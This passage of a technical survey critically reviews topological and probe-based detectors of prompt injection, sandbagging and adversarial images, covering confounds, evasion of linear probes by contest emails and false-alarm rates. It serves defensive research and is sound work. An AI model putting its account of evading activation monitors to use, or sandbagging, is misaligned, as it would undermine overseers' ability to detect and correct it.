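Even with matched documents, the injected text could widen the gaps between prompts simply by making them more varied. As a simplified model, suppose each activation is a sum u + v, where u comes from the request and document and v comes from the inserted text. If u and v are independent, then for two prompts chosen at random, the second marked with a prime,

E‖(u + v) − (u′ + v′)‖² = E‖u − u′‖² + E‖v − v′‖².

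The second term is positive whenever the inserted texts have different effects, whether or not the texts are harmful. It is zero if every prompt receives the same sentence with the same effect. The injections in TaskTracker range from coding exercises to harmful questions and long jailbreaks, so their effects could easily differ.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested harmless inserted text, but with a linear probe instead of barcodes. In 1,204 poisoned examples, they inserted an instruction to answer a second question about the same paragraph. For the matching clean examples, they had GPT-4 write similar questions into the paragraph as ordinary prose, such as a remark that the reader may wonder what the capital of France is, followed by the answer.

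The table shows the probe's ROC AUC on the smallest Phi-3 model. ROC AUC is the probability that the probe gives a random poisoned example a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected question against no added question | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Injected question against similar question as prose | 0.618 | 0.577 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

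In layers 1 and 8, the probe mostly responded to the presence of a question. From layer 16 onwards, it could distinguish an instruction from a mention. The first row may be unreliable because the paper prints the same five figures for a different test, with translation tasks, and one set may be a copying error. The drop in layer 8 doesn't depend on that row, since the probe scored 0.997 at that layer on the main test set.

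Fay and colleagues present early appearance as part of compression's signature. If barcodes behave like the probe, using the same questions in both sets would remove much of the early difference but leave the later one. Checking this would require computing the barcodes, because a probe finds a direction that separates two sets, while a barcode measures spacing within each.

Harmless instructions can also produce much of the change. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 ordinary conversations between users and ChatGPT, which contain requests but no attack. They measured how far the activations moved when the model processed the text, in a space learned for this purpose. The average distance was 0.55 for clean examples, 1.57 for poisoned ones and 1.15 for the conversations, almost 60% of the way from clean to poisoned. When the user's request emphatically told the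 model to ignore instructions in the conversation, the distance fell to 0.54. The length and subject of the conversations can't explain the fall, because the same conversations were used in both cases.

For prompt injection, "specific to attacks" is ambiguous. Abdelnabi and colleagues count any instruction in retrieved text, even a harmless one, as a security problem if the model may follow it, and they trained their probe on harmless injected tasks. A signature that appears for every such instruction would be specific to prompt injection by their definition, but it would not distinguish malicious instructions from harmless ones.

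Length alone is unlikely to explain the learned distances, because in some models the long jailbreaks produced smaller distances than shorter injections. The password-locked models provide another check because the extra text, a password, is in the non-adversarial prompt. In the deeper layers of Mistral 7B, loops appear later when the prompt contains the added text, whether that text is an injection or a password. In LLaMA3 8B, however, loops appear later when the password is absent. Added text therefore can't explain the results for both models, but it could still explain Mistral's.

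### Longer texts in attention maps

In the attention study by Tsai and colleagues, length is a more direct confound because the prefix adds tokens to every attacked text. Each row of an attention map for an encoder such as BERT has one weight per token, and these weights sum to 1, so the average weight in a text of n tokens is 1/n.

The paper prints only one sandbagging prefix, which has ten words and two colons, or 13 tokens if one word is split in two. Adding it to a 72-token text lowers the average weight by 15%, from 1/72 (0.0139) to 1/85 (0.0118). The peak of the Betti-1 curve also fell by 15%, from about 0.013 to 0.011.

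If the plots use raw attention weights as distances, as their small scales suggest, input length could explain the whole sandbagging pattern. Smaller weights would make loops appear earlier and shorten their persistence in the same proportion. The peak could also rise, because 85 tokens form 3,570 pairs and 72 tokens form 2,556. This calculation is approximate, since many restaurant reviews are longer than 72 tokens and the prefix would change their average weight less.

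Rescaling the weights to run from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the problem and may add another. It divides every weight in a map by the difference between the largest and the smallest. If the smallest is near 0 and the prefix creates a connection twice as strong as the previous strongest, every other rescaled weight roughly halves.

A harmless prefix with the same number of tokens would control for length. Tsai and colleagues don't include one in the method they describe, although their illustrative examples pair an injection prefix with the harmless "Write secure code for:". If the code-injection experiment used such prefixes, its texts were better matched than the sandbagging texts. Its results were also less uniform.

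Ordinary features of a text can also affect the barcode. For RoBERTa, Tsai and colleagues cite an analysis in which readability and median sentence length were related to how much longer the longest 0-bar was than the next. These relationships disappeared under sandbagging, and Tsai and colleagues interpret this as an effect on the model. But the sandbagging prefix also changes the readability and sentence lengths of every text. The analysis compared p-values for 816 pairs of features, and a change in a p-value doesn't establish that the correlation changed.

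### Unfamiliar inputs

Harmless inputs can produce wider gaps just by being unlike the training data. In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) trained one ResNet-18 on MNIST digits and another on CIFAR-10 photographs. They then gave both networks unfamiliar images without attacking either one. The digit network received samples from EMNIST, a related collection that also contains handwritten letters, and the photograph network received samples from CIFAR-100.

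They took the 512 activations of the layer before the output, drew 150 images at a time and computed the 0-bars and 1-bars. They repeated this 50,000 times for each set of images to get a distribution for every statistic. The table shows the 95% intervals for the average length of the 0-bars.

| Network trained on | Training images | Test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 to 1.118 | 0.996 to 1.113 | 1.303 to 1.460 |
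| CIFAR-10 | 1.452 to 1.586 | 1.529 to 1.719 | 2.272 to 2.460 |

Judging by the midpoints, unfamiliar images had 0-bars about 31% longer than test images in the digit network and 46% longer in the photograph network. Prompt injection changed the mean 0-bar death in the same direction. The intervals for the longest 0-bar overlapped, and so did the distributions of loop persistence. Datta and colleagues give no loop counts, so we can't tell from their study whether unfamiliar inputs also have fewer loops, which is the part of compression that scaling doesn't explain.

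They conclude that a network can't simplify unfamiliar inputs the way it simplifies inputs that resemble its training data. This fits neural collapse, since training doesn't teach a network to group images of classes it never learned.

The number of classes could explain some of the difference more simply. A sample of 150 images contains about 15 per class for CIFAR-10 but only 1.5 for CIFAR-100. Each CIFAR-100 image therefore has fewer images of its class nearby, so its nearest neighbour may be farther away even if the network handles both datasets equally well. Unfamiliar images from only ten classes would make a fairer comparison. Scale may also matter, since Datta and colleagues don't mention normalisation.

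This result shows that wider gaps are not unique to attacks, but it can't establish that unfamiliarity caused the wider gaps in language models. Fay and colleagues describe the compressed state as an out-of-distribution way of operating, so the natural control is harmless but unusual prompts, which their comparisons don't include.

An injected task can be unusual in several ways, such as abruptly changing the subject. Abdelnabi and colleagues ruled out a change of subject as the only signal, because the probe still detected injected questions on the same subject as the paragraph. They leave open whether the activations reflect the meaning of the added task or structural features, such as an instruction appearing in an unexpected place.

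### Sampling

To check for sampling noise, Fay and colleagues randomly split the clean prompts into two groups and compared their local dispersion ratios, which measure how evenly nearby activations spread in different directions. They did the same with the poisoned prompts. The differences stayed close to zero, so such splits don't produce the gap between clean and poisoned prompts.

Such a split can't test the other explanations, because both halves have the same sources, lengths and degree of familiarity. The difference between a clean and a poisoned cloud can be written as

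observed difference = effect of the attack + effect of other differences + sampling error.

Drawing more prompts reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove other differences between the clean and poisoned sets. In layer 16 of Mistral 7B, clean and poisoned barcodes became easier to separate as the point clouds grew from small samples to 1,500 prompts. This would also happen if the two sets differed only in the source of their documents.

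Unequal sample sizes can create a topological difference on their own. In the separate experiment on Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues used attacks from a public prompt-injection contest and had Phi-3-medium write 100 clean counterparts. The clean barcode has 64 0-bars and 12 loops, while the attacked barcode has 50 0-bars and 4 loops. The number of 0-bars indicates the number of distinct points, so the attacked cloud had fewer points. A cloud with fewer points will usually have wider gaps and fewer loops even without an attack.

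The main statistic, 0-bar death, also gave conflicting results in this experiment. Its median rose under attack from 56.07 to 58.85, but its mean fell from 55.43 to 51.73. Fay and colleagues attribute the fall to a few points that merge at very small scales, so they prefer the median. This is reasonable, but the experiment still compares two small point clouds, one of texts written by contestants and the other of texts written by a language model.

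### A matched experiment

A test of specificity would use five versions of each prompt, all built from the same set of user requests and documents, so that every point cloud has the same number of points. Every version except the original would contain inserted text of the same token length at the same position.

| Version | What the comparison with the attack tests |
|---|---|
| Original document | The total change |
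| Document with an injected instruction | The attack itself |
| Same content phrased as ordinary prose | Whether added text is enough |
| Harmless but unusual passage | Whether unfamiliarity is enough |
| Injected words in random order | Whether disrupted text is enough |

The unusual passage should be as improbable under the model as the injected instruction. Researchers can check this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in each. They should compute each barcode twice, once from the raw activations and once after scaling every activation vector to the same length.

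The experiment also needs random perturbations of the activations themselves. Let xᵢ be the clean activation of prompt i, and add to it a random vector rᵢ of length δ, the distance that the attack moved that layer's activations on average. In thousands of dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to xᵢ − xⱼ. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖(xᵢ + rᵢ) − (xⱼ + rⱼ)‖² ≈ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 2δ².

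Every gap therefore widens. If δ is 5, a gap of 10 becomes √150, or about 12.2. A loop that ran from 10 to 14.1 would run from 12.2 to 15.8, appearing later but persisting for 3.6 instead of 4.1. Random movement can therefore produce the wider gaps and later loops seen under prompt injection, but it reduces loop persistence, which prompt injection usually increased. Loop persistence and loop counts would therefore be more informative than the mean 0-bar death.

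For image classifiers, the corresponding comparison would use attacked images, the same images with equally large random noise, and unfamiliar images from the same number of classes. Su and colleagues include a noise control, and Datta and colleagues include unfamiliar images, but neither study includes all three conditions.

The researchers should state in advance which statistics they expect to rise or fall. The topological change would be specific to the injected instruction if attacked clouds differed from every control in the predicted direction, in several models and after rescaling. If ordinary prose produced the same change, the cause would be the added content. If the unusual passages produced it, the change would be a general response to unfamiliar text, even when that text is harmless.

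## Can topology detect adversarial inputs?

A filter that blocks a malicious image or prompt before the model acts on it has to classify each input separately. Several topological methods instead compare a whole batch of inputs with clean ones, so an alarm means only that the batch probably contains attacks. Because these methods pool evidence from many inputs, a perfect score on batches is only weak evidence that they would work on single inputs.

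### Graphs of handwritten digits

In 2017, Gebhart and Schrater tried four detection rules on the activation graphs of individual MNIST digits. Their network had one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers and classified 98.7% of clean digits correctly. For each image, they kept only the strongest 1% of edges in each layer, then extracted the neurons and edges in every cluster whose bar was longer than a chosen threshold.

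Class matching ranks neurons by how often they appear in the subgraphs of clean training images from each class. It finds the class whose usual neurons best match a new image's subgraph, and flags the image if the network predicts a different class. Average matching relies on the observation that attacked images resemble all classes more than clean images do, so it flags images with an unusually high average similarity to the classes. The remaining rules flag images whose subgraphs have an unusual average edge weight or an unusually large number of edges.

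Gebhart and Schrater took 50 digits and used the Carlini–Wagner attack to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, which gave 450 attacked images. In the basic version of the attack, the target class only had to score highest. In the confident version, the target's raw score had to beat the runner-up's by 20, which raised the average Euclidean distance from the original image from 1.83 to 3.54. They also tested the detectors on 450 clean images. The table gives the best result for each rule.

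| Rule | Basic attack: accuracy | False alarms | Missed attacks | Confident attack: accuracy | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class matching | 86.4% | 102 | 20 | 92.5% | 61 | 6 |
| Average matching | 88.5% | 45 | 58 | 93.8% | 45 | 11 |
| Average edge weight | 93.1% | 33 | 29 | 95.0% | 30 | 15 |
| Edge count | 96.9% | 18 | 10 | 98.4% | 14 | 0 |

Counting edges worked best, reaching the paper's headline accuracy of 98%. However, Gebhart and Schrater compared several thresholds on the same test images, so the best results are somewhat optimistic. When they lowered the persistence threshold for edge counting from 0.1 to 0.05, the rule missed 158 of the 450 basic attacks instead of 10.

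One of the other scores is doubtful. At a threshold of 0.1, class matching raised 235 false alarms in the test with basic attacks but 61 in the test with confident ones. False alarms depend only on the clean images, which seem to have been the same in both tests, so the two numbers should match.

The study has no non-topological baseline, such as simply checking whether an image still has the black background of a clean MNIST digit. The Carlini–Wagner attack leaves no pixel exactly black, so this check would probably detect all 450 attacks with no false alarms, unless the attacked images were rounded first.

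Gebhart and Schrater cite a review by Carlini and Wagner which found that earlier detectors weren't robust, especially against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. They nevertheless write that they can't envision how an attacker with full knowledge of their own detector could do it much harm, but they didn't try to build such an attack.

### Learning from clean images

The detector of Goibert and colleagues also judges one image at a time, but it uses the whole barcode of the under-optimized edges. To compare two barcodes, it plots each bar as a point with its birth and death as coordinates. It then projects both sets of points onto lines in 50 directions and measures how far apart the projections are. The average over all directions approximates the sliced Wasserstein distance SW, which gives two images x and x′ the similarity

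K(x, x′) = exp(−SW(x, x′) / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A one-class support vector machine learns the region that clean barcodes occupy and flags images outside it. It needs no attacked images for training, which matters because a defender rarely knows the attack in advance.

Goibert and colleagues tested their detector with LeNets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The attacks were PGD, Carlini–Wagner and the Boundary attack, which uses only the network's decisions. They compared their detector with two established ones. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's activations lie from the clean class means, adjusted for the spread of the activations. The other uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many directions the data spread in around a point.

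The barcodes beat both baselines on three of the four datasets and did about equally well on CIFAR-10. Most of the scores appear only in plots, but the paper reports ROC AUC values for a weak PGD attack on SVHN. The attack changed no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range.

| Detector | Trained on clean and attacked images | Trained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| Barcodes | 0.884 | 0.873 |
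| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.835 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.772 | 0.712 |

The barcode detector's performance dropped the least when the detectors had no attacked images to learn from. Unlike the two baselines, it also scored almost as well on adversarially trained networks as on ordinary ones. Attacks made on a separate copy of the LeNet architecture and transferred to the target gave similar results to direct attacks.

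Only part of this success comes from topology. A detector that fed the raw weights of the same edges to the support vector machine, without computing barcodes, was competitive with the two baselines on the LeNets. Using only the number of bars worked as well as using the full barcode in the two simplest settings, but not on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method detected PGD better than LID did, but both detectors were largely ineffective against Carlini–Wagner and Boundary attacks. Goibert and colleagues had even tuned the method's settings to each attack in this test. In the main experiments, they cross-validated the settings of all detectors and kept the best. If they chose by detection score, as seems likely, attacked images influenced even the detectors trained only on clean images.

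### Local intrinsic dimensionality

LID has a longer history as a detector, and a discouraging one. Ma, Li and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2018, in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. The method doesn't use persistent homology, but like the 0-bars it depends on distances between neighbouring points. If r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k are the distances from an activation vector to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

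LID = −[(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹.

In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a point's nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far from it. With two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, the estimated local dimension is about 2.9, and at distances 1.8 and 2 it is about 19. Ma and colleagues found higher estimates for adversarial images than for clean ones and trained a detector to use this difference across layers.

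Athalye, Carlini and Wagner evaluated the detector the same year in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found that it missed adversarial images that the network misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker didn't know the detector was in use.

LID was already known to miss such images when the barcodes beat it in 2022. Goibert and colleagues also attacked only the classifier, not their detector. Their success against the Boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, suggests that the detector isn't limited to gradient-based attacks, but the Boundary attack wasn't designed to avoid detection either.

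### Testing a batch of images and texts

In *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025) try to detect attacks in batches of inputs to CLIP and BLIP. These models turn images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. CLIP classifies a photograph by picking the label whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. An attack changes the photograph so that a wrong label is closest.

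Vu and colleagues treat the image embeddings of a batch as one point cloud, X, and the text embeddings as another, Y. They compute the barcodes of both clouds and compare them with two "losses". Total persistence adds up the bar lengths in dimension i, each raised to a power α:

Persᵢ(X) = Σ (d − b)^α,

where b and d are a bar's birth and death. The total-persistence loss adds the differences between the two clouds over all dimensions:

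L_TP(X, Y) = Σᵢ |Persᵢ(X) − Persᵢ(Y)|.

The finite 0-bars have a total length of 3 for the unit square and 6 for the square with doubled coordinates, and the loops have total lengths of 0.414 and 0.828. With α = 1, the loss adds the differences between the two squares, giving 3 + 0.414 = 3.414. Both clouds are squares, so the loss responds to scale as well as shape.

The multi-scale kernel loss compares every bar p = (b, d) of one cloud with every bar q of the other. If q̄ is q with its birth and death swapped, the loss in each dimension is

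(1 / 8πσ) Σ [exp(−‖p − q‖² / 8σ) − exp(−‖p − q̄‖² / 8σ)].

Two identical bars of length ℓ contribute (1 − exp(−ℓ²/4σ)) / 8πσ, and two bars with very different births and deaths contribute almost nothing. This loss therefore behaves like a measure of similarity, despite its name, so a rise in it doesn't necessarily mean a greater mismatch.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images with five CLIP and three BLIP models. Vu and colleagues kept the texts fixed and attacked the images with PGD and four other methods. They selected images whose predicted label changed under attack, then replaced the clean versions one by one with the attacked ones. The plotted experiments allowed changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. In these experiments, the total-persistence loss rose steadily in nearly every case. The kernel loss rose for CLIP on CIFAR-10 and BLIP on ImageNet but fell for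 CLIP on ImageNet. Both losses also changed steadily as the researchers added adversarial texts and left the images unchanged.

Vu and colleagues interpret these trends as a disruption of the alignment between images and texts. But when the texts stay fixed, Persᵢ(Y) is constant, so the total-persistence loss can change only if the image cloud changes. Neither loss depends on which text belongs to which image, so an attack could make the images of two labels trade positions exactly without changing either loss.

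Vu and colleagues explain the rise in total persistence by assuming that an attack pushes images towards a new label but does not group them as tightly as that label's clean images. They simulate clusters of points around the corners of a simplex and find that looser clusters generally have higher total persistence for the 0-bars. Their explanation fits the scatter that Su and colleagues measured among attacked images in ordinary classifiers. It also makes false alarms likely for harmless but unfamiliar images, which had longer 0-bars than familiar images in experiments by Datta and colleagues.

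### From a trend to a test

A rising curve becomes a detector only with a rule for when to raise an alarm. Vu and colleagues use a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. Their starting point is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

MMD(P, Q) = sup |E f(X) − E f(Y)|,

where X now stands for a random input from distribution P and Y for one from Q. The supremum runs over a family of smooth functions f, so the MMD is the largest difference in averages that any of these functions can find. With a suitable family, it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. An existing version of the test, SAMMD, compares features from inside the attacked model instead of pixels.

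A barcode describes the whole batch, but the test needs features for each sample. Vu and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient of a topological loss with respect to each sample, which indicates how strongly that sample influences the batch's topology. They add these gradients to the features that SAMMD compares.

A Type I error is a false alarm on a clean batch, and a test's power is the probability that it detects a batch containing attacks. In experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, adding topological features to SAMMD increased its power while keeping Type I errors at about 5%. SAMMD is a good baseline because it already uses the model's own features, so the comparison shows what topology adds. The accompanying code (Bhattarai, Vu and Zollicoffer, 2025) also combines the topological features with three other two-sample tests.

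An alarm from a batch test doesn't identify the attacked images, and batch tests are better suited to detecting frequent attacks than rare ones. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack and that each attack shifts some feature by five standard deviations, which would be easy to see in a single input. In a batch of 4,096 inputs, the average would shift by only about 0.005 standard deviations. Random variation in the average is about 1/√4096, or 0.016 standard deviations, which is three times as large.

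### Barcodes and linear probes

Fay and colleagues report perfect accuracy for their language-model barcodes and compare it with that of linear classifiers on the same activations. The table gives their results for Mistral 7B, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression as the linear classifiers.

| Layer | LDA | SVM | Logistic regression | Barcodes |
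|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.75% | 87% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They conclude that barcodes generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers. But the barcode classifier had a much easier task, because it classified clouds of 4,096 prompts that were all clean or all poisoned, while each linear classifier classified one prompt at a time. The linear classifiers were trained on part of a set of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations.

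Giving the linear classifiers the same task would remove the barcodes' advantage. Logistic regression in layer 1 has the weakest result in the table. If it is 87% accurate on both kinds of prompt, it would flag about 532 prompts in a clean cloud of 4,096 and 3,564 in a poisoned one. Each count would have a standard deviation of about 22 if the errors are independent. Counting the flags would therefore be enough to tell the clouds apart.

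A much worse classifier would also separate clean clouds from poisoned ones. When Fay and colleagues compressed the activations to 128 dimensions with an autoencoder, the accuracy of logistic regression in layer 8 fell to 62.25%. At that accuracy, it would flag about 1,546 prompts in a clean cloud and 2,550 in a poisoned one, a difference of more than 30 standard deviations.

The perfect score for barcodes is also less convincing because the training and test data overlap. Fay and colleagues drew all the clouds from the same prompts, then used 70% of the clouds for training and the rest for testing. Each clean cloud contains about 13% of the 31,134 clean prompts, so the roughly 45 clean clouds in the training set would together contain about 99.8% of them. Almost every prompt in a clean test cloud had therefore already appeared in training. The same applies to the poisoned prompts. A proper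 test would split the prompts before drawing the clouds.

Turning this batch method into a filter for single prompts is difficult. One could add a new prompt to a clean cloud and see how the barcode changes, but a single point has little effect. If the new prompt lies 10 units farther from its nearest neighbour than usual, the mean 0-bar death rises by only about 10/4,095, or 0.0024. Fay and colleagues computed barcodes for single prompts from neurons, but they compared the averages of those barcodes and didn't use them to classify prompts.

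Fay and colleagues call the two approaches complementary and say they care more about what distinguishes the activations than about accuracy. Barcodes are a reasonable tool for that. For detecting prompt injection, though, linear probes look better on the paper's results, since they can already classify a single prompt almost without error on this dataset.

### Attacks written to evade a probe

Fay and colleagues also claim that their signature persists under adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people wrote emails to trick a language-model assistant into following hidden instructions. Some emails had to get past TaskTracker, a linear probe on the model's activations, so their writers had a reason to find text the probe would miss.

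The contestants adapted their attacks to TaskTracker, but the contest included no barcode detector, so they had no reason to avoid changing a barcode. A linear probe measures activations along only one learned direction, so an email that evades it can still lie far from other emails in activation space.

The test compared one barcode of attack emails with one of their clean counterparts, and the median and mean 0-bar deaths moved in opposite directions. Two barcodes are too few to calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and the comparison doesn't show whether a barcode could identify an individual malicious email.

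### Computing time

Fay and colleagues needed about 37 seconds to compute one barcode of 4,096 activations on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Computing barcodes for 128 clouds in each of five layers would therefore take about 6.6 hours per model, which is practical for research. The average is about 9 milliseconds per prompt and layer, but the result arrives only after thousands of prompts have accumulated. Delaying each answer until then would be unacceptable in most applications. By comparison, a linear probe on one activation vector of Mistral 7B needs 4,096 multiplications.

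Detectors based on activation graphs can check an image as soon as it arrives, but they must build a new graph for each one. The largest layer of Gebhart and Schrater's small digit network has 25.7 million connections, so even the strongest 1% make up about 257,000 edges. They warn that class matching may become intractable with thousands of classes. Goibert and colleagues found that their method's running time grows in proportion to the fraction of edges they keep, and that keeping a small fraction gives nearly the same AUC.

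### How many alarms would be correct?

Most of these experiments used about as many adversarial inputs as clean ones. Attacks may be rare in ordinary use, and even a low false-alarm rate can then produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 inputs, there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. In general, if r is the share of inputs that are attacks, t the share of attacks caught and f the share of clean inputs flagged, the share of correct alarms is

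rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

Edge counting, the best rule in the digit experiments, caught every confident attack and flagged 14 of 450 clean images, or 3.1%. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, about 3% of its alarms would be correct. The barcode detector had an AUC of 0.873 on SVHN. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with equal spread, it would catch about 49% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 1% of its alarms would be correct at the same attack rate.

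Such a detector can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a slower, more accurate check. In the first example, an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 1.9%, and the second check has to examine only 5% of all inputs. Blocking every flagged input would reject about 53 legitimate inputs for each attack it stopped.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector in the first example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. If a detector raised no false alarms on 450 clean images, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

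## Can topology-based training, purification or certification make models more robust?

Detecting an attack doesn't correct the model's answer. For that, a defence has to train the model differently, clean the input before the model processes it, or prove that a small change can't alter the answer. Researchers have tried all three with methods they call topological, although some don't use persistent homology. A convincing test needs a strong attack that takes the defence into account, and an ablation that removes the topological part to see whether the gain disappears.

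### Keeping neighbours together

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but usually lowers their accuracy on clean images. *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that accuracy falls because the training disrupts neighbourhoods in activation space. Attacked images tend to lie far from their true class. Training pulls each one towards its clean original, which can drag the original away from its neighbours.

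Their method, TRAIN, trains two networks side by side. A standard network learns only from clean images. An adversarial network learns to classify attacked images, and it must also reproduce the standard network's neighbour relations. Let dᵢⱼ be the cosine distance between the last-layer activations of images i and j, and let ρⱼ be the distance from j to its nearest neighbour. The pair gets the score

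sᵢⱼ = 2 − (dᵢⱼ − ρⱼ).

Dividing this score by the sum over the other images in the batch gives a weight p, which TRAIN treats as the probability that i is a neighbour of j. The adversarial network's activations for the attacked versions give a corresponding weight q. The loss is

L = L_robust + λ Σ [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

where L_robust is the loss of whichever adversarial training method TRAIN is combined with. The added sum is zero when the two sets of weights agree, and it updates only the adversarial network.

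The method represents topology as a weighted neighbour graph and does not compute a barcode. The weights also fall slowly with distance. The nearest neighbour of j has a weight of 2, and an image at an adjusted distance of 1 still has a weight of 1. The loss therefore matches similarities across the whole batch more than it protects particular clusters or loops.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a large ResNet, with attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel. ECAS is another adversarial training method.

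| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.72 | 56.10 | 53.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with TRAIN | 87.07 | 58.51 | 54.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 58.61 | 28.66 | 25.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with TRAIN | 67.47 | 34.99 | 28.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | ECAS | 64.60 | 35.41 | 29.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | ECAS with TRAIN | 65.24 | 35.83 | 30.69 |

AutoAttack is a serious test here because, after training, the adversarial network is an ordinary classifier with no extra component that could block an attacker's gradients. The paper's headline gain in robust accuracy is 6.33 points under the weaker PGD attack, but 3.01 under AutoAttack. Mi and colleagues took the TRADES scores from another paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. The ECAS scores aren't marked as quoted, and TRAIN improves on them by only 0.64 points in clean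 accuracy and 1.14 under AutoAttack.

In an ablation on CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training reaches 60.44% clean accuracy and 24.81% accuracy under AutoAttack. Copying the standard network's raw cosine distances raises these to 64.00% and 24.92%, while TRAIN reaches 66.39% and 25.81%. If adversarial training can also alter the standard network, clean accuracy falls to 62.10%, but accuracy under AutoAttack barely changes, at 25.78%. Most of the clean gain therefore depends on copying a network that adversarial training doesn't alter. The neighbour weights do better than raw distances, but the ablation doesn't test copying the unaltered network's class scores instead.

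The evidence that lost topology causes the lost accuracy is weaker. Mi and colleagues measure topology by how often an image's nearest neighbours correctly predict its class. Every CIFAR value they report for this score is within four percentage points of the network's clean accuracy. The score is almost a second measurement of accuracy, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence of cause.

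### Setting the distance between classes

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, control the arrangement of classes directly. They train one layer at a time and freeze it before starting the next. Each layer minimises

|d_F / d_B − α| + β L_CE,

where d_F is the mean squared distance between activations of different classes and d_B is the mean within a class. L_CE is the classification error of a temporary output layer with random, fixed weights. (The paper's general formula uses total distances, but its targets only make sense for means. With ten equal classes, there are about nine times as many pairs between classes as within them, so the ratio of totals would be near 9 even without any separation.)

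The method is meant to produce compact, well-separated classes, but its target ratio is only slightly above 1. In a small network that distinguishes zeros from ones, α is 1.1. Suppose both classes have the same spread σ, the root-mean-square distance of a point from its class mean, and the means are m apart. Then d_B = 2σ² and d_F = 2σ² + m². A ratio of 1.1 gives m² = 0.2σ², or m ≈ 0.45σ, so the two means are closer to each other than a typical point is to its own mean. A linear classifier can still separate such classes in many dimensions, but this is far from neural collapse. Because the loss takes an absolute value, it also penalises classes that are farther apart than the target.

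The main experiments use networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale and reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. Accuracy on clean images was similar to that of the same kind of network trained end to end. Under attack, accuracy fell more slowly, especially when Ren and colleagues took the prediction from deeper layers. They report these results as curves, without a table.

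The experiments used two weak attacks, Gaussian noise and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes a single step in the direction that raises the error, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many. A network can resist a single step because its gradients are small or misleading near the input and still fail against an attack that searches further. The hidden neurons here use tanh, which is nearly flat for large inputs and so can produce such gradients. Testing with PGD and AutoAttack would show whether that happened.

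The comparison with the end-to-end network also changes both the distance loss and the layer-by-layer training. Training one network layer by layer without the distance loss, and another end to end with it, would help separate their effects. Compact classes may not be enough by themselves to make a network robust, since the collapsed networks that Su and colleagues attacked lost all their accuracy under PGD.

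### Why barcodes are hard to train with

Neither training method uses a barcode, and researchers avoid barcodes partly because they take a long time to compute. Training recomputes the loss at every step, and even a batch of 128 activations has 341,376 possible triangles. Wong, Lee and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers* that the worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of points, edges, triangles and so on in the complex, though the computation is usually much faster on real data. The algorithm is also difficult to run in parallel on a graphics card.

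The gradients can also change direction abruptly. Each end of a bar is the length of one edge, so adjusting that end moves only the edge's two points, and a tiny movement can change which edge determines the length. Suppose a is at (−1, 0), b is at (1, 0) and c is at (0.01, 3). Points a and b merge at distance 2, and c joins them at about 3.16 through b, the nearer point. Shortening that bar pulls c towards b. If c moves to (−0.01, 3), the bar has the same length, but the gradient now pulls c towards a. The direction of the pull turns by about 37° all at once as c crosses the midpoint between a and b, even though the bar's length changes continuously.

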